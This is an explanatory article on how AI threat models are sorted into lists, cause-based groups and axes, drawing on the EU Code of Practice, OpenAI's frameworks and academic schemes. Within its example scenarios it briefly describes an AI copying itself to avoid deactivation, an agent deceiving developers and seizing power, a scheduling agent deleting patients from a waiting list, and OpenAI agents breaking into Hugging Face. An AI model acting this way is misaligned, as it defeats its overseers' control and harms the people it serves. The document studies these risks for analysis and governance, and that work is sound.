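# How AI threat models are classified: lists, groups and axes

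## Threat models and three ways to arrange them

An AI threat model describes how artificial intelligence could lead to a particular harm, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and the result. The harm might come from a single attacker, such as a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help grow a pathogen, or from a whole society handing so many decisions to machines that citizens lose their say in how they live. Dozens of threat models now exist, and they overlap and leave gaps. A taxonomy is any system for sorting them. People who work on AI risk build taxonomies partly to decide where to put their effort, since a safeguard against one threat may not work against another.

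### The basic terms

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. One example is power-seeking, in which future AI systems acquire power and then use it to kill or disempower humanity. A threat model need not show that the harm will happen. Bales compares the exercise to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers study the failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention.

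*Threat Models (AI)*, a page that indexes posts on the subject on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a threat model more simply, as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It also gives a stricter definition from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which requires both a development model and a risk model. The development model explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), and the risk model explains how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe.

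The development half matters more than it may seem to. Bales assumes, without arguing for it, a future in which many governments and companies hold power, change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. An author who expects one machine to outrun everybody in a week starts from a different world. Two threat models can sit side by side in a taxonomy and still be incompatible, because they rest on different assumptions about the future. (Some researchers also use "threat model" for their whole map of the possible threats, and others for one region of the map. The narrower sense is the more useful one when the task is sorting.)

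*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes its definitions of "risk" and "hazard", which are easily confused, from risk management. A risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. People usually describe it in terms of its sources, the events that might occur, their consequences and their likelihood. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chin identifies the hazard as an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event as the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence as mass injury and death. The risk includes this whole chain and its likelihood.

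Sources define hazards differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, which does not easily cover a capability that a model has but is not using. Chin counts the capability as a hazard because it can serve medical research as well as weapons, and concedes that separating hazards from other sources of risk is partly subjective. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates "AI hazards", which are potential dangers, from "AI incidents", in which harm has occurred.

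Authors also differ on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Chin treats existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as a special case. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe under this definition, even though humanity would recover. Bales reserves "catastrophe" for the existential kind, so the same pandemic would not qualify. A risk that is missing from a taxonomy of "catastrophic" risks may therefore fall below the author's threshold rather than have been overlooked.

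Three more terms describe where harm comes from.

- **Misuse** is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a language model write phishing emails.
- **Misalignment** is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not want it to have. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling agent to shorten the waiting list, and the agent learns to delete patients from it.
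- **Agency** is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing and taking actions. A general staff planning an invasion has it. So does an AI agent, at least in the practical sense that it can use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal with little human oversight. A traffic jam has none, though every driver in it does.

Some authors avoid or question the word "threat". Because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in computer security, the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI), uses the term "risk modelling" instead. The Code defines this as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, and notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Chin also objects that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor,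 when some AI risks have no clear one. Two harms that Bales discusses are examples. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian because of a flaw in the system, without any attack. Wages can also fall because one employer after another replaces staff with AI, even though each employer may be acting reasonably.

The objection is fair and matters in practice, because companies that sign the Code commit to risk modelling, and a team that starts by asking who the attacker is will tend to miss examples like the car and the wages. Calling the work risk modelling does not make the method good, and *A call for better risk modelling*, by Jan and Charbel, finds severe flaws in the current state of the art. Chin avoids both terms, because in finance a risk model is a mathematical object full of probability distributions, and settles on "risk pathway modeling". AI safety researchers have mostly kept "threat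 model" and stretched it to include harms without an attacker. For example, LessWrong files Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* under that heading, though half of the post involves no attacker and describes a society that slowly loses control because its AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure.

### One catalogue in three versions

The simplest ways to arrange threat models are a flat list, a set of groups and a set of axes. One writer on AI safety tried all three within a year while revising a personal catalogue, and explained each change.

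In June 2025, after four years of following the subject, this writer noticed having no clear answer to the question of what, concretely, the threats were. About ten minutes' work produced four:

- a misaligned and highly capable AI agent whose goals have large effects on the real world
- economic disruption, because AI transforms the economy too much
- misuse of AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons
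- a world war in which the combatants use AI tools

This is a flat list, which names threats one after another without stating how they relate. Its writer claims only that these threats exist or could exist. Writing it was still useful because it made a vague anxiety explicit, but the writer found the result jumbled and badly balanced, and had no way to tell whether anything was missing. The items are also different kinds of things: a misaligned agent is a cause, economic disruption is a consequence, and a world war is an event that could have many causes. Bales worries most that several harms might interact and do far more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, and a flat list can't show such interactions.

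In March 2026, the writer was preparing a lecture on AI safety for master's students and rearranged the four items into three groups for a slide that would make the risks concrete. The misaligned agent remained its own group. Economic disruption became part of a broader group, along with Christiano's worry about measurable targets and with gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, politics and culture as AI takes over their roles. The writer put world war with misuse, reasoning that in both cases the danger comes from the humans behind the tools.

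Anyone who groups threats together is claiming that they are alike in some way that matters. Trivial likenesses are easy to find. Bales points out that one could divide the harm from disinformation by the day of the week on which it was spread, which would teach nobody anything. The March groups are more useful than that, but each merger loses something. A sudden collapse in wages could ruin millions of people while elected governments stayed in charge, so economic disruption is not obviously a kind of disempowerment. And war counts as misuse only if "misuse" covers every use of technology that harms humans, which is how the writer understood it. Safety staff at AI companies tend to mean something narrower. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, aim to prevent misuse by keeping "threat actors" away from dangerous capabilities, using measures such as access restrictions and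 monitoring. Those measures suit a terrorist cell but would do little against a great power whose army builds its own models.

The groups were tidier, but they still felt scattered to the writer. So in June 2026 the writer began looking for axes, which are properties on which every threat takes some value. The writer hoped that axes would make it possible to describe cases between the obvious ones, and that they might expose blind spots.

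One axis was the source of threat, meaning whether the harm stems from what humans intend or from what AI systems pursue. Almost any AI failure can be traced back to the people who built the system, so the source was classified by intent. It counted as human if a creator or user wanted the outcome and used AI to get it. The distinction mattered because human and AI goals probably differ in kind, and so may need different countermeasures. The other axis was how much agency is involved and how concentrated it is. A rogue AI system and a terrorist group both concentrate agency in one actor. In gradual disempowerment, nobody in particular aims at the result, which emerges from what everyone does, like a traffic jam.

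Placing threats on an axis is a stronger claim than grouping them, because it requires saying how they differ and by how much. Suppose a fraudster orders an AI agent to make money and lets it choose the methods. The March scheme forces a choice between misuse and misalignment, but on an axis this case can fall somewhere in between. Chin likewise describes a wide spectrum between risks from humans and risks from AI, depending on how autonomously the system operates. The axes give only a rough ordering, since nobody has a unit for either property. Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* draws strong analogies between misuse and misalignment, so the ends of the first axis may be closer together than they look.

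Still, the axes helped the writer find blind spots. The writer noticed that misuse by a few malicious individuals is a different problem from misuse by a state or a large corporation, and also found two threats that neither earlier version had mentioned. One is a race between leading AI laboratories, where the source is human and a handful of actors share the agency. The other is harm from many AI systems interacting with none of them in control.

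### Exhaustive and mutually exclusive

The writer's complaint that no one could tell whether the June 2025 list was complete applies to any taxonomy. A taxonomy is exhaustive if every possible threat has a place in it, and its categories are mutually exclusive if no threat belongs in more than one.

Suppose an insurer sorts road accidents into "driver error" and "mechanical failure". The categories are not exhaustive, because neither covers an accident in which a careful driver in a well-maintained car hits a deer. They are also not mutually exclusive, since a crash caused by a drunk driver and worn-out brakes fits both.

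The three groups of March 2026 do not cover every case. Suppose a faulty AI system blacks out a regional power grid. This fits none of the groups, because nobody used the system to do harm, it was not pursuing a goal of its own, and the damage took seconds. Bales would call it an accident. Kenton and colleagues have an area of risk called "mistakes", alongside misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which come from incentives and the wider environment and would barely be reduced by changing one actor's behaviour.

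A trivial taxonomy can have both properties. "Harms that somebody intended" and "all other harms" cover everything and never overlap, but the second category puts the blackout in with an AI takeover and is useless for planning. A taxonomy also does not always need both properties. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes its own types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". For example, an attack with an engineered pathogen endangers both public health and public security. Overlap matters little to a company working through a checklist, since considering the pathogen twice is a much smaller mistake than never considering it. It matters more when tallying incidents, because an incident that belongs to two categories will inflate the total unless there is a rule for counting it.

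### An order of work

One person went from a list to groups to axes. This is also a useful order to work in, because each version supplied the material for the next. The argument in March for moving war into the same group as misuse was that humans use the tools in both. Three months later, the same idea, applied to every threat, had become the source-of-threat axis. Someone who starts with axes has to guess which properties matter before looking closely at any threats.

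The field did not develop in this order. Researchers were drawing grids of AI risk by 2015, and the EU was still issuing a plain list of risk types in 2025.

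## Writing a flat list of threats

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, gives a plain list of five risk types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. These types are too broad to use for choosing safeguards. Companies that sign the Code use them as prompts for compiling a more specific list of their own, which is the hard part. They have to decide what the list is for, what falls outside it, how much harm an item must threaten, and what counts as one item, preferably before naming any threats.

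### Purpose, scope and severity

OpenAI keeps two different lists. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework, it described the older one as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

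The two frameworks set very different bars for severity. For the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 patients would clear the lower bar but not the higher one, unless the economic damage was enormous. (Both are far below Chin's several million deaths.)

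OpenAI's two lists treat persuasion differently because they serve different purposes. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, explaining that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. The 2026 list includes manipulation because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy the EU Code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation.

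An author should also state what is out of scope, so that readers can tell deliberate omissions from oversights. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) explicitly excludes military uses of AI while acknowledging their importance.

### One attack, four entries

Suppose a small terrorist group uses an AI model to get past failures in the laboratory, makes a pathogen more transmissible with the model's help, and releases it. People brainstorming a list of threats could record this scenario as any of the following:

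- terrorists with access to powerful AI
- AI that can enhance pathogens
- AI that lowers the barriers to making biological weapons
- an engineered pandemic

A flat list can include the same biological attack four times, listed separately by actor, capability, mechanism and outcome. All four descriptions are accurate, but anyone who compares dangers by counting entries will overestimate biology's share. If a manager gives each entry to a different team, four teams may work on the same attack without knowing it.

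Deleting three of the entries would not fix the problem, because they overlap without being identical. Terrorists with powerful AI might attack a power grid rather than start a pandemic, and an engineered pandemic might begin with an accident by well-meaning researchers. Cutting either entry would lose one of these cases.

A better method is to rewrite each candidate as a full sentence that states who or what acts, with which capability, by what steps and with what result. "Terrorists with access to powerful AI" then becomes at least two sentences, one about pathogens and one about the grid. The pathogen sentence matches the one for "AI that can enhance pathogens", so the two can be merged. Each remaining item is a complete threat model in the sense defined earlier.

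This still leaves open how finely to divide the items, since a list could have one entry for biological weapons or one for every known pathogen. OpenAI's revisions suggest listing two threats separately when they need different tests or different safeguards. In 2025 the company split an older category called "Model Autonomy" into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It said it separated self-improvement because the risk and the evaluations that measure it were both distinct. The company kept biological and chemical weapons together, using biological tests as the indicator for both, but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

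Published lists also mix kinds of item. The World Internet Conference report has five areas of risk: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. Misuse is something people do, critical systems are things that get damaged, and "catastrophic" is a degree of severity. An engineered pandemic started by criminals would belong in both the misuse and catastrophic areas. The severity category has some justification, since the report recommends different responses for harms that spread fast, harms that accumulate slowly and harms that are difficult to reverse. But recording severity as a separate property of every item would be cleaner.

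### Collecting candidates from the literature

The Code suggests looking for risks in places such as incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and public consultations. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues looked in academic writing instead. They used the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which they read as covering large-scale threats to whole societies or economies.

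The review began with a comparison of two search strategies. Loose combinations of words such as "systemic" and "harm" returned relevant documents about 13% of the time, while searches built mostly on exact phrases such as "catastrophic risk" did so about 25% of the time. The better strategy found 1,781 documents in three databases, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all of these, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 86 for the final review.

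Uuk and colleagues arrived at 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They listed them alphabetically to avoid implying that some are more severe or likely than others.

A separate list contains 50 sources of risk, such as "terrorist access", "dangerous development races" and "automation bias" (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). This division follows the AI Act, which distinguishes a risk from the sources that cause or contribute to it. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source, so a combined list would have to repeat each harm under every cause or choose one cause arbitrarily. In the bioweapon case, "terrorist access" and "ability to enhance and modify pathogens" are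 both sources, and the harm falls under "warfare", which includes biological weapons.

Separating causes from harms removes much, but not all, of the double counting. The "governance" category describes regulators failing because AI changes too quickly, and "rapid development outpacing regulation" is also one of the 50 sources. "Ability to persuade" and "widespread use of persuasion tools" are also both sources, and could probably be merged. Uuk and colleagues call this a first version, based on a rapid review, which they planned to refine.

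The method records what academics have discussed without judging whether it is plausible, so the presence of a category is not evidence that the danger is real. The search also excluded blogs and websites, where AI safety researchers publish much of their thinking, so Christiano's *What failure looks like* would not have qualified.

### Attaching tests and thresholds

Regulators and developers have good reason to prefer lists, because each item can have its own test, a threshold that triggers action and a person responsible for it. An axis is harder to use this way, since an engineer cannot run an evaluation for "diffuse agency".

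The EU Code shows how much can hang on a single entry. The Commission released it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signatories must always assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials.
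- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each of these, a company must write scenarios, evaluate the model, work out how the harm could arise, and estimate its probability and severity. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

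Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They compile candidates from the five broad types and then check whether each one qualifies as systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that use the model. The case for calling it systemic is stronger if the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few actors cause disproportionate damage.

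The checklist leaves considerable room for judgement. One of the Code's examples is harm to public mental health. If millions of people form unhealthy attachments to a chatbot, the harm grows with the number of users and may be hard to undo. A company could still argue that the risk does not qualify because much weaker chatbots have the same effect, so it is not specific to advanced capabilities.

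Like Uuk and colleagues, the Code lists sources separately. It names 37: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and 13 features of the model's design or surroundings. The bioweapon scenario appears under public health, CBRN capabilities and the CBRN specified risk, but these entries are in different lists with different functions, so the repetition is not a problem.

Under the cybersecurity item in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework then directs OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

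On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. Some training and evaluation continued, but a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The threshold tied specific measures to a finding about Astra, though a break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had also pushed the company to tighten its controls.

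Giving each item a responsible person is less common than you would expect from the argument for lists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes accountability among the elements that developers' policies share, but describes it as oversight of how a company carries out its policy. In the governance framework, OpenAI makes one legal entity responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU Code, but names no person responsible for cyber offence or manipulation.

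Listing a threat does not create a test for it. The EU Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI sets out tiers for three in its framework and describes its approach to the fourth, manipulation, as exploratory. The company argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than evaluating the model beforehand. That may well be right about influence operations, which depend on how people use a model over time. But it leaves manipulation without the tiers and pre-release tests that are much of a list's appeal.

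### What the lists leave out

The table compares the three lists. "Candidate" means that signatories must consider the risk when compiling their own list but may conclude that it is not systemic.

| Threat | EU Code | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specified | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Specified | Research only | Covered, threat models in development |
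| Cyberattacks | Specified | Tracked | Covered |
| Loss of control | Specified | Self-improvement tracked; other aspects research only | Covered, most tiers exploratory |
| Manipulation | Specified | Absent | Covered, no tiers |
| Concentration of power | Candidate | Absent | Absent |
| Threats to economic security | Candidate | Absent | Absent |

The gaps at the bottom follow from the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria are sensible for deciding which tests to run before releasing a model, but they make it hard for slow, cumulative harms to qualify. For example, if wages fall over ten years because thousands of employers adopt AI, no evaluation of a single model will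 measure the danger, and governments may have time to respond.

But Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident. Developers' lists are therefore weakest on many of the risks that the academic literature describes. A company can pass every test on its list and still contribute to gradual disempowerment, which has no threshold for any one model to cross.

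## Grouping threats by cause

A list allows a separate test for each threat, but it shows little about which threats resemble each other. Grouping threats by cause is meant to show this. If two harms start in the same way, one kind of safeguard may stop both, so anyone who groups them together is guessing that they share a remedy. The most familiar scheme began with two groups, accident and misuse, and most later schemes cover something it left out.

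### Accident and misuse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the prevailing approach at the time was to divide risks into accidents and misuse. Misuse covers people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm. For example, a political operative might fake a video of an opponent, or an insurgent might turn a small drone into a bomb that finds its own target. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

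Each group had its own specialists and remedies. People who worried about misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology, where a discovery can also be used for good or harm, and discussed reviewing AI research before publication. Those who worried about accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers for systems whose behaviour people could understand and which would not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions.

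The division has lasted because intentional and unintentional harms need different remedies. An identity check might stop a terrorist, but it does nothing about a car that misreads the road. Chin still reports the division as the usual way to sort risks by intent, and gives different measures for each side: customer checks and stronger security for intentional harm, and better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures for unintentional harm.

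### The structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both groups but thought that together they left out a great deal. Each group focuses on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The chain of causes is often much longer, and the best place to intervene may come earlier.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking train schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that hesitated could face a mobilised enemy with its own troops still at home, so even defensive decisions pushed the continent towards war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as their designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more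 useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

The second example is better documented. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the car already had a working emergency brake.

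Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the environment and incentives around a decision its "structure". They argue that structure affects how people use AI, as in the Uber case, and that AI can also change the structure. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state to track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

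They compare the structural view to asking why a slope became so steep rather than what set off the avalanche. They argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. The Uber crash fits this description only partly. A single engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved that pedestrian, but the next team would have faced the same pressure to turn it off, so structure explains why such crashes keep happening better than it explains any one of them.

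The remedies differ too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted regulation, legal liability and international norms that change everyone's incentives at once. They also wanted engineers to work with historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

### Two schemes with four groups

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, turned competition into a group of its own and divided accidents in two. They name a type of cause for each of their four groups:

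- **Malicious use** has an intentional cause, as in bioterrorism.
- **AI race** has an environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe AI or to hand control to it.
- **Organizational risks** have an accidental cause. A laboratory with a weak safety culture might leak a dangerous model or ignore its own staff's warnings.
- **Rogue AIs** have an internal cause, because the danger comes from the goals of the AI system itself.

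The race group covers cases where competition could lead sensible people to choose something terrible. Suppose military leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of disaster for humanity, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think that leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10 percent risk. Appealing to their good intentions would change little, because the pressure comes from the opponent.

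Separating organizational risks from rogue AIs fixes a different weakness. The 2019 definition counts both a car crash and an AI takeover as accidents. Unlike an oil spill, however, an AI system with goals of its own might resist efforts to contain it, for example by copying itself to avoid deactivation. Safety inspections that look for faults such as frayed cables are poor preparation for that kind of resistance.

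The malicious-use group is less successful. The grouping assumes that its members share a remedy, but this is only partly true. The group includes terrorists who use AI to cause a disaster and governments or corporations that use AI to entrench their own power. Restricting access to the best models helps against the terrorists but may leave those models in the hands of the governments and corporations that pose the other threat. Hendrycks and colleagues see this tension and recommend a balance.

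One story in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also fits two groups. A biotechnology start-up releases a model to approved researchers, somebody leaks it, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions. The paper puts this story under malicious use, but lists leaks among the organizational risks. Stopping either the leak or the extremists would have prevented the deaths, so a team responsible for only one group of risks would miss one of the two ways to prevent them.

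Google DeepMind's scheme also has four groups, but divides accidents according to what the AI system "knew". Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper whose authors include Kenton, Orr and Dafoe, define its four areas as follows:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
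- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

Here, a system "knows" something if the information is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. Suppose a lending model rejects too many minority applicants because part of it responds to their protected status. Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment, since an engineer could in principle find the cause inside the model. They count it as a mistake if a chatbot jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, because the chatbot didn't have that information.

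Distinguishing misalignment from mistakes helps an engineer decide where to look. Examining the model may be enough to find misalignment, while mistakes depend on the setting in which people use it. Shah and colleagues would guard against misalignment by treating a possibly misaligned system like an untrusted employee, monitoring it and limiting its access. They recommend ordinary safety engineering against mistakes, such as releasing a system in stages and keeping it away from decisions with extreme stakes.

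Shah and colleagues then set mistakes and structural risks aside. They think ordinary engineering practice has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work for AI mistakes too. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, devote a whole group to accidents and cite Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The disagreement is partly about severity, because Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm to humanity as a whole, and neither disaster came close to that. They exclude structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily create alone.

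Shah and colleagues group threats by their remedies, but say that this "is not a categorization", because the groups overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the company's computers. Shah and colleagues would then apply the defences for both misuse and misalignment.

Terms vary even within one company. The third area is "mistakes" in the paper but "accidents" in Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of it. In 2019, an AI system that slipped out of control would have been the most extreme kind of accident, but in the announcement it falls under misalignment, which is a separate area.

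### Three groups and what they merge

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy.

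In the report, a "systemic" risk is one that comes from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. The EU uses the word for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so it counts a bioweapon attack as a systemic risk, whereas the report classifies it as malicious use.

The malfunction group combines threats that the four-group schemes separate. It includes both a chatbot that invents a legal case and an AI system that escapes human control. This grouping suits a survey of evidence for policymakers, who may want to know first whether anybody meant harm. It is less useful to an engineer, for the reasons that led DeepMind to separate mistakes from misalignment.

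The report has no group for competitive pressure. It includes this pressure among the difficulties of risk management, where the pace of development gives companies a reason to put speed first. Grey and Segerie (2025) explicitly defend a similar choice in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). They also use three groups (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks), but put race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, failures of collective action and unpredictability in a separate list of "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every kind of risk more likely or more severe.

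Separating amplifiers from the groups helps in one respect. A race between laboratories harms nobody by itself, but it makes a leak, a badly tested release and a misaligned agent all more likely. If it is listed separately, nobody has to choose between the race and a group when classifying an incident. The drawback is that ordinary accidents no longer fit in any group. If a well-meaning company's faulty system blacks out a city, Grey and Segerie can call the accident an amplifier, but the accident causes the harm directly instead of making another risk worse.

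Risks from interactions among AI systems are hard to place in any of these schemes. An earlier version of the textbook, CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, classifies these risks as misalignment, while DeepMind's scheme usually classifies them as structural. Grey and Segerie mention them among the cases that don't fit neatly into one category. Two documents might therefore list different numbers of "misalignment" risks only because they classify the same risks differently.

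### Five scenarios in five schemes

The effect of each change is easiest to see when the scenarios stay fixed.

- **Bioweapon:** terrorists use a commercial AI model to make and release a pathogen.
- **Misaligned agent:** an AI agent deceives its developers and takes power in pursuit of a goal they did not give it.
- **Unsafe release:** a company launches a system that it knows it has tested too little, because a rival is about to launch. The system fails and many people die.
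- **War:** two states use AI systems to fight each other. The systems do as their commanders ask, and the fighting destroys both countries.
- **Loss of work and influence:** employers and governments replace people with AI, one decision at a time, until most citizens have neither wages nor a say in how their country is run.

Where a work does not discuss a scenario directly, the table applies its definitions.

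| Scenario | Accident and misuse only | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Misaligned agent | Accident | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
| Unsafe release | Accident | Accident with structural causes | AI race | Mistakes, misalignment or structural risks | Malfunctions |
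| War | No clear place | Structural | AI race | Structural risks | No section |
| Loss of work and influence | No clear place | Structural | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks, in part |

The bioweapon scenario stays in essentially the same group in every scheme. The misaligned agent does too, in the sense that every scheme attributes the harm to a system doing what nobody wanted, although the other threats grouped with it change considerably. Both scenarios have an obvious culprit, so the original two groups suit them well enough.

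War and the loss of work did not fit any group until structure was added as a cause. That did not settle how to classify them, because Hendrycks and colleagues put both in the same group as the unsafe release. Competition may well drive all three, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not protect wages. None of the eight risk sections in the 2026 report is about war, though its section on cyberattacks covers attackers associated with states. Its section on autonomy covers people's ability to make and act on informed choices, which can weaken, for example, when they trust a machine too readily. Citizens would lose more than that ability in the last scenario.

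The unsafe release is the hardest to classify. Under DeepMind's definitions, its category depends on whether the system "knew" it would cause harm and whether another company would have done the same thing. An investigator might not be able to establish either. In the original scheme, the release is an accident, even though the company knew about the danger beforehand.

### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objects to that last result in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) He thinks that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some chance of it in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger expects that, without regulation, companies will deploy AI recklessly because much of the possible damage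 would fall on others.

Krueger considers both words misleading. "Accident" makes the harm sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster. Neither word describes a company that sees a danger, tolerates it and hopes for the best. Krueger therefore asked people to stop drawing the distinction without caveats, and later added that the main objection was to treating the words as a dichotomy.

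Several respondents defended the word "accident". The alignment researcher John Wentworth told Krueger that the word usually suggests a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, as in many industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more forgiving, because it implies that no specific person or organisation was at fault.

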